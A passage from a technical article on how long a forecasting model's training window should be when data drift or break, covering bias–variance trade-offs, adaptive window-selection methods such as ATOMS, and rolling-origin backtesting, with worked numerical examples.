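where w* is the window with the lowest error. With σ = 1 and q = 0.0003, the best window is 100 days and its error is 0.02, half from noise and half from drift. A window of 1,000 days has an error of 0.10, and so does a window of 10 days. But a window of 50 or 200 days has an error of only 0.025, so the shop needs to get the length only roughly right.

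The expanding window does badly here in the long run. Each daily step has a standard deviation of only 0.017, too small to notice against noise of 1, but over 1,000 days the level typically moves by 0.55. After 10,000 days the expanding window's excess error would be about 1, as large as the noise. A frozen model is even worse. An average of the first 100 days would have an excess error of 0.29 after another 900 days, against 0.10 for the expanding window and 0.02 for the 100-day rolling window. Comparing only the frozen and expanding models would show a large gain from retraining but miss the further reduction from 0.10 to 0.02 with the rolling window.

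If the level rises steadily by c per day, an average over the last w days lags by half the window, so its squared bias is c²w²/4. The window with the smallest mean squared error is $(2\sigma^2/c^2)^{1/3}$ days, where σ² is the noise variance. For c = 0.001 and σ = 1, that is 126 days, with an error of 0.012, compared with 0.25 for a 1,000-day window.

*Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (2026) treats the same trade-off more generally, for a method that uses a model's past errors to put margins around its forecasts. It holds the total change over the history fixed while the number of observations T grows. Without drift, it is best to use all the data. With smooth drift, the best window grows in proportion to $T^{2/3}$, so with a thousand times as much data, the best window is a hundred times as long. The best window is also longer if observations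 stay correlated over long stretches, because neighboring observations repeat much of the same information and more of them are needed to average out the noise.

*Near-optimal Moving Average Estimation at Characteristic Timescales* (Haeri, Beal and Jerath, 2020) describes adding noise to several simulated signals, including a random walk and a steady ramp, and trying to recover each one with moving averages of different lengths. An intermediate length worked best. Faster change also raised the lowest error that any moving average could reach, which nearly tripled when the frequency of a sine wave was quadrupled.

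Real series differ in how much they drift. *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019) compared windows for forecasting US consumer price inflation one month ahead, from January 1988 to November 2017. Rolling windows of 120 to 240 months worked well. Shorter windows gave noisy estimates, and longer ones included data from when inflation behaved differently. On a series of realized volatility, a measure of recent price swings, the error barely changed between windows of 250 and 1,000 observations, and the expanding window did about as well. The formula gives a flat curve like this when q is close to zero and the window is long enough to average out most of the noise.

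### From an average to a regression

A single average has no inputs. Pesaran and Timmermann worked out the trade-off for any number of them, using the regression with one break described earlier:

$$y_{t+1} = \begin{cases}\beta_1' x_t + u_{t+1} & t \le T_1\\ \beta_2' x_t + u_{t+1} & t > T_1\end{cases}$$

The noise u has variance σ₁² up to the break and σ₂² after it. A forecaster at date T fits the coefficients by least squares on the data from date m onward and predicts the next outcome. No further break occurs before that outcome arrives. The mean squared forecast error is then

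$$\mathrm{MSFE}(m) = \sigma_2^2\,(1 + B_m + E_m)$$

The 1 stands for the noise in the next outcome, $B_m$ is the squared bias from old data, and $E_m$ is the estimation variance, both in units of σ₂². Pesaran and Timmermann prove that starting the window one observation earlier never lowers the squared bias. It lowers the estimation variance or leaves it unchanged if the noise was no larger before the break than after it. The total can be lowest when the window starts at the break, somewhere before it, or at the beginning of the data.

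According to their first proposition, the best share of pre-break observations is larger when the coefficients changed little, when the noise increased at the break, and when few observations have arrived since. If only the noise changed, and it increased, the forecaster should use the full history. If it decreased, adding a few old observations can raise the error even when adding all of them lowers it. In the shop example, if the level stays the same but the old days have five times the noise variance of the new ones, adding one old day to the 100 new ones raises the error from 0.0100 to 0.0103, while adding all 900 lowers it to 0.0046.

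The second proposition averages over the possible values of the inputs. For a single input with mean zero and variance ω², normally distributed like the noise, and a constant noise variance σ²,

$$\mathbb{E}[e^2] = \sigma^2 + \omega^2(\beta_1-\beta_2)^2\,\frac{v_1(v_1+2)}{v(v+2)} + \frac{\sigma^2}{v-2}$$

where $v_1$ is the number of old observations used and v the total. With ω = σ = 1, a change of 0.1 in the coefficient and the 900 and 100 observations from before, the excess error is 0.0091, as it was for the average. The new element is ω². The more the input varies relative to the noise, the more a wrong coefficient costs, and the fewer old data are worth keeping.

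They also derive how many old observations to keep. If the noise and the typical inputs did not change at the break, the best share of old data in the window is

$$\frac{v_1}{v_1+v_2} = \frac{1}{2\,v_2\,R}, \qquad R = \frac{(\delta' x_T)^2}{x_T'\,\Sigma^{-1}x_T}$$

Here $v_2$ is the number of observations since the break, δ is the change in the coefficients divided by the standard deviation of the noise, $x_T$ is the vector of inputs for the forecast, and Σ is the average of $x x'$ over the window. The numerator of R is the squared change in the forecast caused by the break. The denominator measures how hard the forecast is to estimate, and it tends to grow with the number of inputs. For the shop, R is δ²/σ². With δ = 0.1 and 100 new days, the share is 1/(2 × 100 × 0.01), or one half, which is why the best window in the table keeps 100 old days. If the share is 1 or more, the forecaster should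 keep all the old data.

Because R depends on $x_T$, the best window can differ from one case to the next. In the earlier example, a jump in interest rates made homeowners riskier but did not change the risk of tenants. If the regression has separate terms for the two groups, R is zero for tenants, so the bank should use its whole history for them. For homeowners, it should keep few or none of the old loans. A single window for all applicants is a compromise between what suits tenants and what suits homeowners.

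In Pesaran and Timmermann's own simulations, however, old data often did not help. They simulated samples of 100 or 200 observations with a break a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and ran each case 5,000 times. When the coefficients changed, a model fitted only to data from after a known break date had a squared error 8% to 69% lower than a model fitted to everything. When only the noise changed, the model fitted to everything did better by up to 17%. Estimating the best share of old data from the formula generally did slightly worse than discarding them all, because the formula needs the date and size of the break, which are both hard to estimate. Pesaran and Timmermann therefore proposed choosing or averaging windows by their recent forecast errors.

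Old data are more useful when the noise is large compared with any plausible break, and stock returns are the standard example. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) analyzes a break halfway through 500 observations, where the full sample has a squared bias of δ²/4. By the inequality above, the full sample still gives a better estimate than the post-break data alone if the mean moved by less than 0.089σ. For daily returns with a standard deviation of 1%, that is 0.09 percentage points a day, or about 22 points a year. Average returns would have to change by more than this very large amount before dropping the year of data before the break improved the estimate.

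Pesaran and Pick (2011), in *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, compared an expanding window with one that started at the last break found by a statistical test. They used weekly returns of futures on 20 stock indices, up to November 2008. The post-break forecasts were less biased, as the theory predicts, but the expanding window's root mean squared error was 3% lower on average. The expanding-window forecasts were significantly better on 35% of the indices and significantly worse on none.

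### When yesterday's outcome is an input

The regression results depend on *strict exogeneity*, the assumption that the inputs in each period are independent of the noise in all periods, past and future. This is plausible if the shop predicts sales from the weather, but it fails if the shop predicts today's sales from yesterday's, because yesterday's sales contain yesterday's noise. Forecasters often use such *autoregressive* models, and Pesaran and Timmermann concede that their assumption is often unrealistic.

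They had already studied the autoregressive case separately. Pesaran and Timmermann (2003), in *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*, start from the model

$$y_t = \alpha + \beta y_{t-1} + \sigma\varepsilon_t$$

where β measures persistence, the degree to which a high value today means a high value tomorrow. Least squares underestimates β in short samples, even when nothing has changed. In their simulations with a true β of 0.9, the estimate was too low by 0.37 on average with 10 observations, by 0.20 with 20 and by 0.04 with 100. A model fitted only to the days since a recent break is therefore biased too, which cannot happen under strict exogeneity.

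Old data can partly cancel this bias. If persistence drops from 0.9 to 0.6, old observations raise the estimate while the short sample lowers it, so a few old observations reduce both bias and variance. In the simulations, the bias was lowest with three old observations, even when 100 new ones were available. If persistence instead rises from 0.6 to 0.9, both effects lower the estimate. But with only 10 to 20 new observations, adding up to 30 old ones still reduced the bias, because the short-sample error was so large.

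A β that is too low makes the forecast return to the average too quickly, so the forecast is too low when the latest value is above average and too high when it is below. These errors cancel out over time if the average has not changed and the noise is symmetric, so a badly biased coefficient need not bias the forecasts overall.

Pesaran and Timmermann found that keeping 10 to 20 old observations gave the most accurate forecasts after a moderate change in β. Using too many raised the error only slightly. With 100 old and 100 new observations, the root mean squared error was close to 1.02, against 1.006 if there had been no break. When the average of the series moved from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1, long windows of up to 100 old observations did best. A series with β = 0.9 varies around its average with a standard deviation of about 2.3, so a shift of 1 is hard to distinguish from its normal movements.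 Pesaran and Timmermann suggest that results like these are an important reason why the expanding window is so hard to beat in practice. The finding applies to breaks of about this size, and a shift of 5 would give very different results.

Old data did much more harm in the simulations with strict exogeneity in the background, although some of them also used autoregressive models with similar changes in β. This is probably because of the role of ω² in the second proposition. Another persistent series drove the outcome in those simulations, so the outcome varied far more relative to its noise, and a wrong coefficient multiplied a much larger number.

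*Finite sample forecast properties and window length under breaks in cointegrated systems* (Nocciola, 2019) extended the analysis to cointegrated series, which wander individually but stay tied to each other, like the prices of the same good in two cities. In one simulation, the tie weakened and the constant in the relation rose. With 10 observations from after the break, adding five old observations gave the worst forecasts. The error fell steadily as more were added, and using all 100 old observations gave the best forecasts. With 100 new observations, adding 30 old ones was worst and adding three, which is close to adding none, was best. A forecaster who hedges by keeping a moderate amount of old data can therefore do worse than one who keeps all or none of it.

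### Conditions that return

So far the old conditions have never returned. If they do, as in the earlier case of a second recession, the recent data can be the misleading ones. Suppose the shop's sales ran at their normal level for 700 days, were 0.3 higher for 200 days while a competitor was closed, and have been back to normal for 100 days, again with σ = 1.

| Data used for the average | Excess error |
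|---|---|
| Last 300 days (rolling window) | 0.0433 |
| Last 100 days, since the latest break | 0.0100 |
| All 1,000 days (expanding window) | 0.0046 |
| First 700 days (frozen model) | 0.0014 |
| All 800 days at the normal level | 0.0013 |

The rolling window is worst because two thirds of it comes from the unusual period. The frozen model nearly matches the ideal, so retraining did harm here. Pesaran and Pick give the general rule that each break inside the window adds a bias equal to the break's signed size times the share of the window before it, so a rise and a later fall partly cancel. Here the expanding window's bias is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.9, or −0.06. If the second move had been another rise of 0.3, the bias would have been 0.48 and the error 0.23.

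Pesaran and Timmermann simulated both patterns with 100 observations and two breaks at known dates, and compared using the full history with using only the data after the last break. Discarding the old data lowered the squared error by 49% when a coefficient fell from 0.9 to 0.7 and then to 0.5, but by 9% when it fell to 0.7 and returned to 0.9. The reduction was 26% when the coefficient rose from 0.3 to 0.5 and then to 0.7, and 1% when it returned to 0.3 instead. In that last case, the full history did slightly better when the date of the last break was estimated instead of known. A return to old conditions thus removed most of the added error from using old data, but it rarely made the full history the better choice.

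To get the best result in the table, the shop had to know which old days resemble today. If it records whether the competitor is open, it can add that as an input, just as the bank could add the interest rate. The input helps only if the training window includes days with the competitor open and days with it closed, and a rolling window may have dropped the earlier closure by the time the competitor closes again.

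*Memory in Deep Time-Series Models* (2026) makes a similar argument about neural networks that forecast a series from its recent past. A network that can look up stored past episodes keeps them separate instead of blending them into a compressed internal state, which makes a sudden jump in demand easier to predict if a similar one happened a year earlier. *When Does Retrieval Help Time-Series Forecasting?* (2026) found that looking up old patterns helped most when the model's input was much shorter than the recurring period. The benefit faded as the input approached a full period, and beyond that it was negligible or negative.

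Both papers are about the data a model consults when it makes a forecast, not the data it was trained on, but the limit probably applies to training windows too. A shop with yearly seasons needs at least a year of sales data, and the second and third years mostly reduce noise. For a lender whose conditions follow a ten-year credit cycle, a three-year window covers less than one full cycle.

### Rare crises

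Crises recur, but a short training window will usually contain none. If one year in ten is a crisis year, and crises come at random, a three-year window contains none 73% of the time and a thirty-year window 4% of the time. A model trained on a window without a crisis will treat the next crisis as an ordinary year.

Recent accuracy is a poor guide to whether old data help. Suppose that each year independently has a 10% chance of being a crisis year, and that a long-history model has an excess error 0.01 higher than a short-history model in calm years but 0.30 lower in crisis years. The long-history model's error is 0.021 lower on average, but higher in about nine years out of ten. A company that compares the two models over three years will see no crisis 73% of the time, and will then pick the short-history model.

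In May 2023, the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked Huw Pill, the Bank of England's chief economist, why the Bank looked at only the last 30 years to judge the risks to inflation when it had existed for more than 300. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (Pesaran and Smith, 2024) recounts that Pill pointed to the policy regime, because the Bank had targeted inflation for those 30 years but not in earlier periods of high inflation. The paper adds that the 30 years up to 2019 were also free of large shocks like Covid-19 and the effects of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In February 2022, the Bank forecast inflation of 5.5% for the first quarter of 2023, and the actual figure was 10.2%. This error doesn't prove that a longer history would have helped, since other central banks made similar errors and the Bank's forecasts also rest on assumptions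 about future energy prices.

The main objection to long memory, which Pill's answer points to, is that past crises may differ too much from the next one. Suppose crises raise a lender's default rate by m points on average, and their individual effects vary around m with standard deviation τ. A model trained on data without a crisis predicts no rise, and its expected squared error in the next crisis is m² + τ². A model that uses the average of k past crises has an expected squared error of τ² + τ²/k. The old data help if τ²/k is smaller than m², so even a single past crisis is worth keeping if the average effect exceeds the spread. With m = 15 and τ = 5, the typical error is 15.8 points with no past crisis, 7.1 with one and 5.6 with four. The number of loans hardly matters here, because a million loans from one crisis measure its effect very precisely but are still only one example of a crisis.

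## Methods that choose the training window from the data

After a break, the shop's best training window depends on the date and size of the break, which the shop doesn't know. Many forecasters set the window length by convention, and ten years is a common choice for US inflation. Several procedures use the data instead. Some pick one window, and others keep the whole history but give old data less weight.

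### Scoring candidate windows on recent data

The simplest method is cross-validation, which Pesaran and Timmermann proposed for choosing the window. The shop sets aside its latest days, say 30. For each candidate starting date, it forecasts each of those 30 days as the average of all days from the starting date to the day before the forecast. It picks the starting date with the lowest squared error and forecasts tomorrow from all the days since then. The method needs no estimate of the break, and it works with any model the shop can refit many times.

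But 30 days is a short test. If one forecast equals the true level and another is off by 0.3, with daily noise of 1 as before, the worse forecast will have the lower squared error 21% of the time over 30 days and 7% of the time over 100 days. If it is off by only 0.1, it will still have the lower squared error 31% of the time over 100 days. A longer test reduces the role of luck, but it may include days from before the break and so favor windows that suited the old level.

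Cross-validation also reacts late to breaks. If every candidate window must contain at least 40 days before the 30 test days, no candidate starts less than 70 days ago. If a break happened 50 days ago, every window the shop can choose includes data from before it, however large the break was.

### Averaging, down-weighting and combining forecasts

Pesaran and Pick avoid choosing a single window by averaging the forecasts from many. Suppose the shop has 900 days of data from before a break and 100 from after it, and averages the forecasts from windows of 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000 days. The latest 100 days are in all ten windows, while the earliest 100 are only in the longest. Because each day also counts for more in a shorter window, a recent day gets about 29 times the weight of one of the earliest.

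The shop can also set such weights directly, for example by halving a day's weight for every 40 days of age. With other models, the forecaster multiplies each case's loss by its weight during fitting. Giraitis, Kapetanios and Price choose the rate of decay by cross-validation, which again depends on having enough test data.

The economists Todd Clark and Michael McCracken combine just two forecasts, one from an expanding window and one from a rolling window:

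$$\hat y = c\,\hat y_{\text{expanding}} + (1-c)\,\hat y_{\text{rolling}}$$

They derive the weight c that minimizes the expected squared error. In their simulations and economic examples, the combination often beat either forecast alone. The table shows the excess error of each method in the shop example. The rolling window has 100 days, so it happens to start exactly at the break.

| Method | Break of 0.1 | Break of 0.3 |
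|---|---|---|
| Expanding window | 0.0091 | 0.0739 |
| Rolling window of 100 days | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Best single window | 0.0075 | 0.0097 |
| Average over ten windows | 0.0067 | 0.0467 |
| Weights that halve every 40 days | 0.0090 | 0.0115 |
| Half expanding, half rolling | 0.0053 | 0.0215 |
| Best mix of expanding and rolling | 0.0053 | 0.0090 |

After the small break, the average over ten windows beats the best single window because it can give old days a little weight, while a single window counts each day fully or not at all. After the larger break, most of the ten windows are badly contaminated by data from before the break, and the average is nearly five times worse than the rolling window. An equal mix of expanding and rolling forecasts is a reasonable hedge. To do better, the shop would have to set c to 0.53 after the small break and 0.11 after the large one, which again requires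 knowing the size of the break.

Exponential weights do well after both breaks, and they suit slow drift even better. For the random walk described earlier, with q = 0.0003, halving the weight every 40 days gives an excess error of 0.0173, compared with 0.0200 for the best rolling window. However, the weights limit the shop to the equivalent of about 115 days of data. If nothing changes for 1,000 days, the excess error stays near 0.0087, compared with 0.0010 for the expanding window.

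None of these methods does well just after a break. Ten days after a jump of 0.3, the expanding window has an excess error of 0.089. The best possible mix of the old and new averages has an excess error of 0.048, five times its error at day 100. The shop could find that mix only if it knew the size of the jump.

### Matching the forecast of a trend regression

Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014), in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, choose a window for regressions whose coefficients change smoothly. The ideal window would bring the estimated coefficients closest to today's true ones, at least for the inputs that matter today. Since nobody knows the true coefficients, the method substitutes an estimate:

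1. Test whether the coefficients have changed at all, with the Bai–Perron test for breaks. If the test finds no change, use the full history.
2. Otherwise, pick a long "pilot" window by cross-validation. Fit a regression to it in which each coefficient may follow a straight line over time, and read off the values at the end of the line. Call these $\tilde\beta$.
3. For each candidate length R, fit an ordinary regression to the latest R observations, giving $\hat\beta_R$.
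4. Choose the R that minimizes $\big((\hat\beta_R - \tilde\beta)'x_T\big)^2$, where $x_T$ holds today's inputs.

The method picks the window whose forecast comes closest to that of the trend regression. The end of a fitted trend line does not lag behind a rising level as an ordinary average does. But the trend line is noisier, so the pilot window has to be much longer than the candidates. Because the criterion includes $x_T$, it can choose different windows for the homeowners and tenants in the earlier example.

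Inoue and colleagues prove that their choice of window does as well in large samples as a choice based on the true coefficients. The proof allows the previous period's outcome as an input and covers forecasts several steps ahead, which Pesaran and Timmermann's methods did not. On US data, the method improved forecasts of output growth more than those of inflation, because the coefficients in the output regressions varied more.

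The proof assumes smooth change, and a sudden break can distort the trend regression. If the level jumps halfway through the pilot window, the end of the fitted line overshoots the new level by a quarter of the jump. If it jumps with a tenth of the window left, the end of the line reflects only about 37% of the jump, and the method would then favor a window that also misses most of the break.

Djogbenou (2026), in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities*, extends the method to factor models, which economists use when they have hundreds of data series. The forecaster first condenses the series into a few common *factors* and then uses these as inputs. The window now affects the forecast twice, because the forecaster estimates both the factors and the regression coefficients from it. With N series and T periods, the excess error is of order

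$$\frac{1}{R} + \frac{1}{N} + \frac{R^2}{T^2}$$

The 1/N term comes from estimating the factors, and no choice of R can remove it.

Djogbenou simulated 100 series over 100 to 500 periods and compared the method with using the full sample. The root mean squared forecast error was 53% to 56% lower when the coefficients jumped halfway through, and 42% to 49% lower when they rose steadily. Applying the original method without accounting for the estimation of the factors gave smaller reductions, of 39% to 52% and 31% to 37% respectively. But the simulated changes were so large (the main coefficient tripled and the constant went from 1 to 5, with noise of 1) that almost any method that dropped the first half would have beaten the full sample. When nothing changed, the method did up to 4% worse than the full sample. Djogbenou suggests testing for instability first, as Inoue and colleagues do.

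### Doubling the window until the data disagree

Earlier theoretical work on learning from drifting data assumed that the learner knew a limit Δ on how much the distribution could change per step. With one observation per step, the learner then fixed the window in advance at about $(\nu/\Delta^2)^{1/3}$ observations. Here ν is the *VC dimension* of the family of models, the size of the largest set of cases that the family can label in every possible way. With ν = 2 and Δ = 0.001, the window is 126 observations, even if the data do not drift.

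*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) removes the need to know Δ. Its procedure starts with a window containing only the latest observation. It compares each model's average loss over the current window of r observations with its average loss over the latest 2r. If the largest gap across the model family is below a threshold, it doubles the window and repeats the comparison. Otherwise, it trains on the latest r observations.

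The procedure never estimates the drift itself. Doubling the window reduces the estimation error by a known amount, and the added error from drift can't exceed the true version of the gap that the procedure has just measured. A small gap therefore means that doubling is safe. With probability at least 1 − p, the resulting error in estimating the models' current losses is at most a constant times

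$$\min_{r\le T}\left[\frac{C_1}{\sqrt r} + \max_{t<r}\|P_T-P_{T-t}\| + C_2\sqrt{\frac{\log(\log(r+1)/p)}{r}}\right]$$

The norm is the largest difference in expected loss between two periods for any model in the family. $C_1$ depends on the complexity of the family, and $C_2$ on the range of the loss. Apart from the small log-log term, this is the error of a learner given the best r in advance. Mazzetto and Upfal also prove that, for binary classification, no procedure can improve on this in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

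The bound depends on how far past distributions are from today's, so changes that reverse themselves add little to it. In one of Mazzetto and Upfal's examples, the labels of two small groups of cases flip back and forth at every step. The distribution moves by Δ each time but is never more than Δ from today's. The earlier methods guarantee an error of order $\Delta^{1/3}$, or about 0.1 for Δ = 0.001. The adaptive procedure can use the whole history, and its error approaches the order of Δ.

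The constants matter a lot in practice. For a loss between 0 and 1, the gap in average loss between the latest r and the latest 2r observations can't exceed 0.5. With $C_1 = C_2 = 1$ and p = 5%, the threshold stays above 0.5 until r reaches 4,096. A lender with 5,000 loans would therefore train on the latest 4,096 however much borrowers had changed. Mazzetto and Upfal offer theory but no experiments. Their procedure also has to find the largest gap over all models. For many model families this is too hard to compute exactly, although an approximation gives a weaker guarantee.

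### Keeping the largest window that is not clearly worse

Huang and Wang (2023), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, compare fitted models instead of whole families. A drift detector, by contrast, only signals that something has changed. In each period, the rule works as follows:

1. Fit a model to the latest period, another to the latest two periods, and so on back through the history.
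2. Take the model fitted to the latest k periods. For every shorter window i, compute its average loss on the latest i periods and subtract the loss of the model fitted to exactly those periods.
3. Reject window k if any of these differences exceeds a threshold τ(i).
4. Use the largest window that passes every comparison.

The model fitted to the latest i periods always has the lowest training loss on them, so the rule has to allow a margin. For smooth losses like squared error, Huang and Wang set

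$$\tau(i) = C\,\frac{d}{B\,i}\,\log(\cdots)$$

where d is the number of parameters, B the number of observations per period, and C a constant that the user chooses. The logarithm grows slowly with the length of the history. The margin shrinks as i grows because a longer stretch of recent data gives a more reliable comparison.

In the shop example, the difference in loss is the squared gap between two averages. Suppose the shop sets τ(i) = 4/i, which tolerates a gap of two standard errors, and a jump of 0.3 occurs after 900 days. Ignoring random variation in the averages, the rule keeps the entire history for the first 49 days after the jump, because the evidence against using the old data is too weak. By day 100 after the jump, it has cut the window to 300 days. Its excess error is then 0.043, compared with 0.074 for the expanding window and 0.010 for the new days alone. After a jump of 0.1,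 the rule never drops the old data.

If the shop lowers the threshold to 1/i, the rule keeps only 150 days at day 100, and the error falls to 0.017. But a tolerance of one standard error produces many false alarms, because even without a break, a given stretch of recent days differs from a much longer history by more than one standard error about a third of the time.

Refitting the model for every possible window would take a lot of computation. A faster version tries only windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 periods and so on, plus the longest one available, so a history of 3,650 days needs 13 fits. It also permanently discards the data outside the chosen window, so the next window can be at most one period longer. After a false alarm, the forecaster therefore has to wait for new data to replace what was discarded, and if old conditions return, the data collected under them are no longer available.

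The theory divides the history into segments within which the best parameters move by less than the estimation noise. For smooth, strongly convex losses, the total excess loss grows in proportion to the number of segments, and Huang and Wang prove that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. If the best parameters zigzag by tiny amounts forever, the whole history counts as a single segment.

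Their test on real decisions concerns nurse staffing and uses weekly emergency department visits for vomiting in New York City from January 2019 to December 2023. They assumed that a hospital needs one nurse for every three visits. The penalty is 0.7 for each missing nurse and 0.3 for each surplus nurse, so the best decision is to schedule enough nurses to cover demand in 70% of weeks. The model is therefore a single staffing level, which the hospital estimates from the weeks in its window. The benchmarks were fixed windows of 1, 2, 4, 26, 52, 104 and 208 weeks.

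The rule cut the cost by between 3% and 64% compared with these benchmarks. The 3% reduction was against the best fixed window, which the hospital could have identified only in hindsight. Windows reaching back more than six months cost about twice as much as using only the previous week, which is unsurprising for a period that includes the pandemic.

In a second test, Huang and Wang used a linear regression on temperature, rainfall and sunshine to predict daily electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria from 2016 to 2020. Here the rule only matched the best fixed window, which was 30 days.

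The constant C was 5 for nurse staffing, 10 for electricity, and 0.3 and 0.5 in two simulations. The right value depends on the noise and the kind of model. Huang and Wang leave a method for setting it automatically to future work. A different C might well erase a 3% advantage. The larger gains over windows of six months or more seem less likely to disappear, because a hospital that chose one of those windows by convention would have paid far more.

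### Model complexity and window length

So far the model has been given and only the window was open. A flexible model needs more data than a simple one, so it needs a longer window and takes in more outdated data. Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, argue that forecasters should therefore choose the model and the window together. They bound the excess error of a model from family F, trained on the latest k periods. With probability at least 1 − p, it is at most a constant times

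$$\min_{f\in F}\mathcal{E}_t(f) \;+\; M^2\left(r_k(F)+\frac{\log(1/p)}{B_k}\right) \;+\; M^2\max_{t-k\le\tau\le t-1}\mathrm{TV}(P_\tau,P_t)$$

The first term is *misspecification*, the excess error of the best model in the family under today's conditions. A richer family makes it smaller. The second term is the uncertainty from having only $B_k$ training cases. In this term, $r_k(F)$ measures how easily the family fits random noise, and for a linear model with d inputs it is at most a constant times d/$B_k$. The third term is the error from using old data. TV is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, and M bounds the size of outcomes and predictions. A longer window shrinks the second term and either raises the third or leaves it unchanged.

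One of their examples compares a straight line with a flexible smooth curve. The true relation is a line plus a wave of height γ, and the slope of the line changes by η each period. The bound gives these results, leaving out constants:

| | Straight line | Flexible curve |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecification | γ² | 0 |
| Best window | $\eta^{-1/2}$ | $\eta^{-3/5}$ |
| Error at the best window | $\gamma^2 + \eta^{1/2}$ | $\eta^{2/5}$ |
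| Best window for η = 0.001 | 32 | 63 |
| Error for η = 0.001 | γ² + 0.032 | 0.063 |

With η = 0.001, the line works better unless the wave is higher than about 0.18. If the drift is a thousand times slower, the curve works better once the wave is higher than about 0.05. So for the same relation between inputs and outcome, a simple model can be better when drift is fast and a flexible one when it is slow.

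The bound is pessimistic for small drifts, so it is more useful for explaining the trade-off than for choosing a window. Its third term grows in proportion to the drift, whereas the squared error in the shop example grows with the square of the drift. For a level that rises by 0.001 per day, the exact calculation earlier gave a best window of 126 days, and the formula in the table gives 32. Capponi and colleagues show that an error proportional to the distance is unavoidable in the worst case, but a steady trend is not the worst case.

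The ATOMS procedure chooses a model and a training window together. Each month, it fits candidates that combine four types of model (random forests and three kinds of penalized linear regression) with training windows of 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 months, or all available data if that is less. The data begin in September 1987, so the longest window always covers all available data, making it an expanding window. ATOMS sets aside a random 20% of each month's trading days for validation and compares the candidates on them.

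Comparing models has the same difficulty as training them, because old validation days may favor models that suited old conditions. ATOMS therefore chooses how far back to look separately for each pair of models. It calculates the difference in their squared errors over the latest month, the latest two months and so on. For each window, it estimates staleness as the largest disagreement with the result from any shorter window, beyond what noise can explain, and adds the statistical uncertainty. It uses the window with the smallest sum. Comparing two models on the same days also cancels much of the noise that affects both.

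ATOMS then selects a model by tournament. It picks one candidate at random, compares all the others with it, and keeps those that beat it. It repeats this with the remaining models until none beats the one it picked. Capponi and colleagues prove that the selected model is nearly as good as the best candidate, up to a penalty for stale and scarce validation data.

### The test on 17 industry portfolios

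Capponi and colleagues forecast the returns of 17 US industry portfolios from January 1990 to November 2016, using 129 predictors. In each of the three recessions in that period, a preliminary comparison found that a linear model trained on the latest 64 months beat a random forest trained on all past data in more than half of the industries.

The main test compares ATOMS with versions that each use a fixed number of past months for validation. These versions choose from the same candidates as ATOMS, including all the training windows, so their training windows can still vary. The measure is out-of-sample R², the proportion by which the squared error is lower than that of always forecasting a return of zero.

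| Method | 1990–2016 | 1990 recession | 2001 recession | 2007–2009 recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMS | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| Latest 32 validation months | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.096 | −0.001 |
| Latest 128 validation months | 0.041 | −0.031 | 0.123 | 0.035 |
| All validation months | 0.043 | −0.031 | 0.117 | 0.039 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, latest 36 months | 0.035 | −0.009 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
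| Regime-switching model | −0.026 | −0.441 | 0.081 | −0.008 |

Over the whole period, ATOMS has an R² of 0.049, 14% above that of the best fixed validation window. In absolute terms, it removes another 0.6% of the squared error. The 14% is the gain from adapting the validation window, not the gain over a single model retrained on an expanding window.

The advantage is clearest in the 1990 recession, but that result covers only five months, from June to October. Capponi and colleagues attribute it to the oil shock after Iraq invaded Kuwait, which made earlier data misleading. The data went back less than three years at the time, so the 128-month version and the version with all months were identical. The 32-month version differed only in dropping the earliest one to five months. From July on, these included October 1987, when the stock market crashed. A few unusual months at the start of the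 data may therefore explain some of the advantage.

In the 2001 recession, ATOMS was only 0.002 ahead of the 128-month version and 0.008 ahead of the one using all months. In the financial crisis, which lasted 20 months, it was 0.002 ahead of the version using all months. Capponi and colleagues attribute the small margin in that crisis to its length, which gave the fixed windows time to collect data from the new conditions. The best fixed window was 32 months in 1990, 128 months in 2001 and all months in 2007–2009. Nobody could have known this beforehand, and an investor who relied on the latest 32 months would have done badly over the full period. A long validation window may contain an earlier crisis, and it can also steady the comparison of models when returns are volatile.

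Capponi and colleagues also turned the forecasts into portfolios. The average monthly Sharpe ratio, which measures return per unit of risk, was 0.333 for ATOMS and 0.303 for the version using all validation months. They assumed a trading cost of 0.04% divided by 252, which is close to zero. At 0.04% per unit of portfolio traded, the turnover of about 12 units a month would cost roughly 0.5% a month. ATOMS would probably still rank higher, because it traded slightly less, but the higher trading cost could remove much of the profit.

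The regime-switching model has two market states and a separate regression for each, and under three years of data is far too little to estimate them with 129 predictors. ATOMS can fall back on simpler models, but it also has little data after a shock. Setting aside 20% of the first month of new conditions, about 21 trading days, gives about four days for validation.

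## How to build a fair test of retraining

A company can test whether retraining helps by simulating it on historical data. It picks an earlier date, trains a model on what it knew then, and compares the predictions with what happened next. Mistakes in the simulation tend to favor the retrained model, because it uses the newest data, which are the most likely to contain information nobody had at the time.

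### Replaying the past one month at a time

Suppose an insurer has 60 months of claims and predicts what each new claim will cost. It learns the true cost two months later, so it knows the costs of month 37's claims at the end of month 39. It uses the last 24 months as the test. Rolling-origin evaluation repeats these steps for each month t from 37 to 60:

1. Set the forecast origin at the end of month t − 1.
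2. Gather only what the insurer knew on that date. With a label delay of d months, the newest usable outcomes come from month t − 1 − d.
3. Fit each competing model to its share of those data, including any choice of settings.
4. Predict the claims of month t and store the predictions.
5. Score the stored predictions when the outcomes arrive, and move on to month t + 1.

To predict month 40, the expanding model may train on months 1 to 37 and a 12-month rolling model on months 26 to 37. The insurer had to finish the frozen model before month 37, so it trained that model on months 1 to 34 and never retrains it. The records must also extend past the last test month, so if they stop at month 60, the insurer can score only months 37 to 58.

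*Personalized Online Machine Learning* (2021) represents such a delay as a gap between training and test data. In its illustration, the first round trains on time points 1 to 15, skips the next five and tests on the ten after that.

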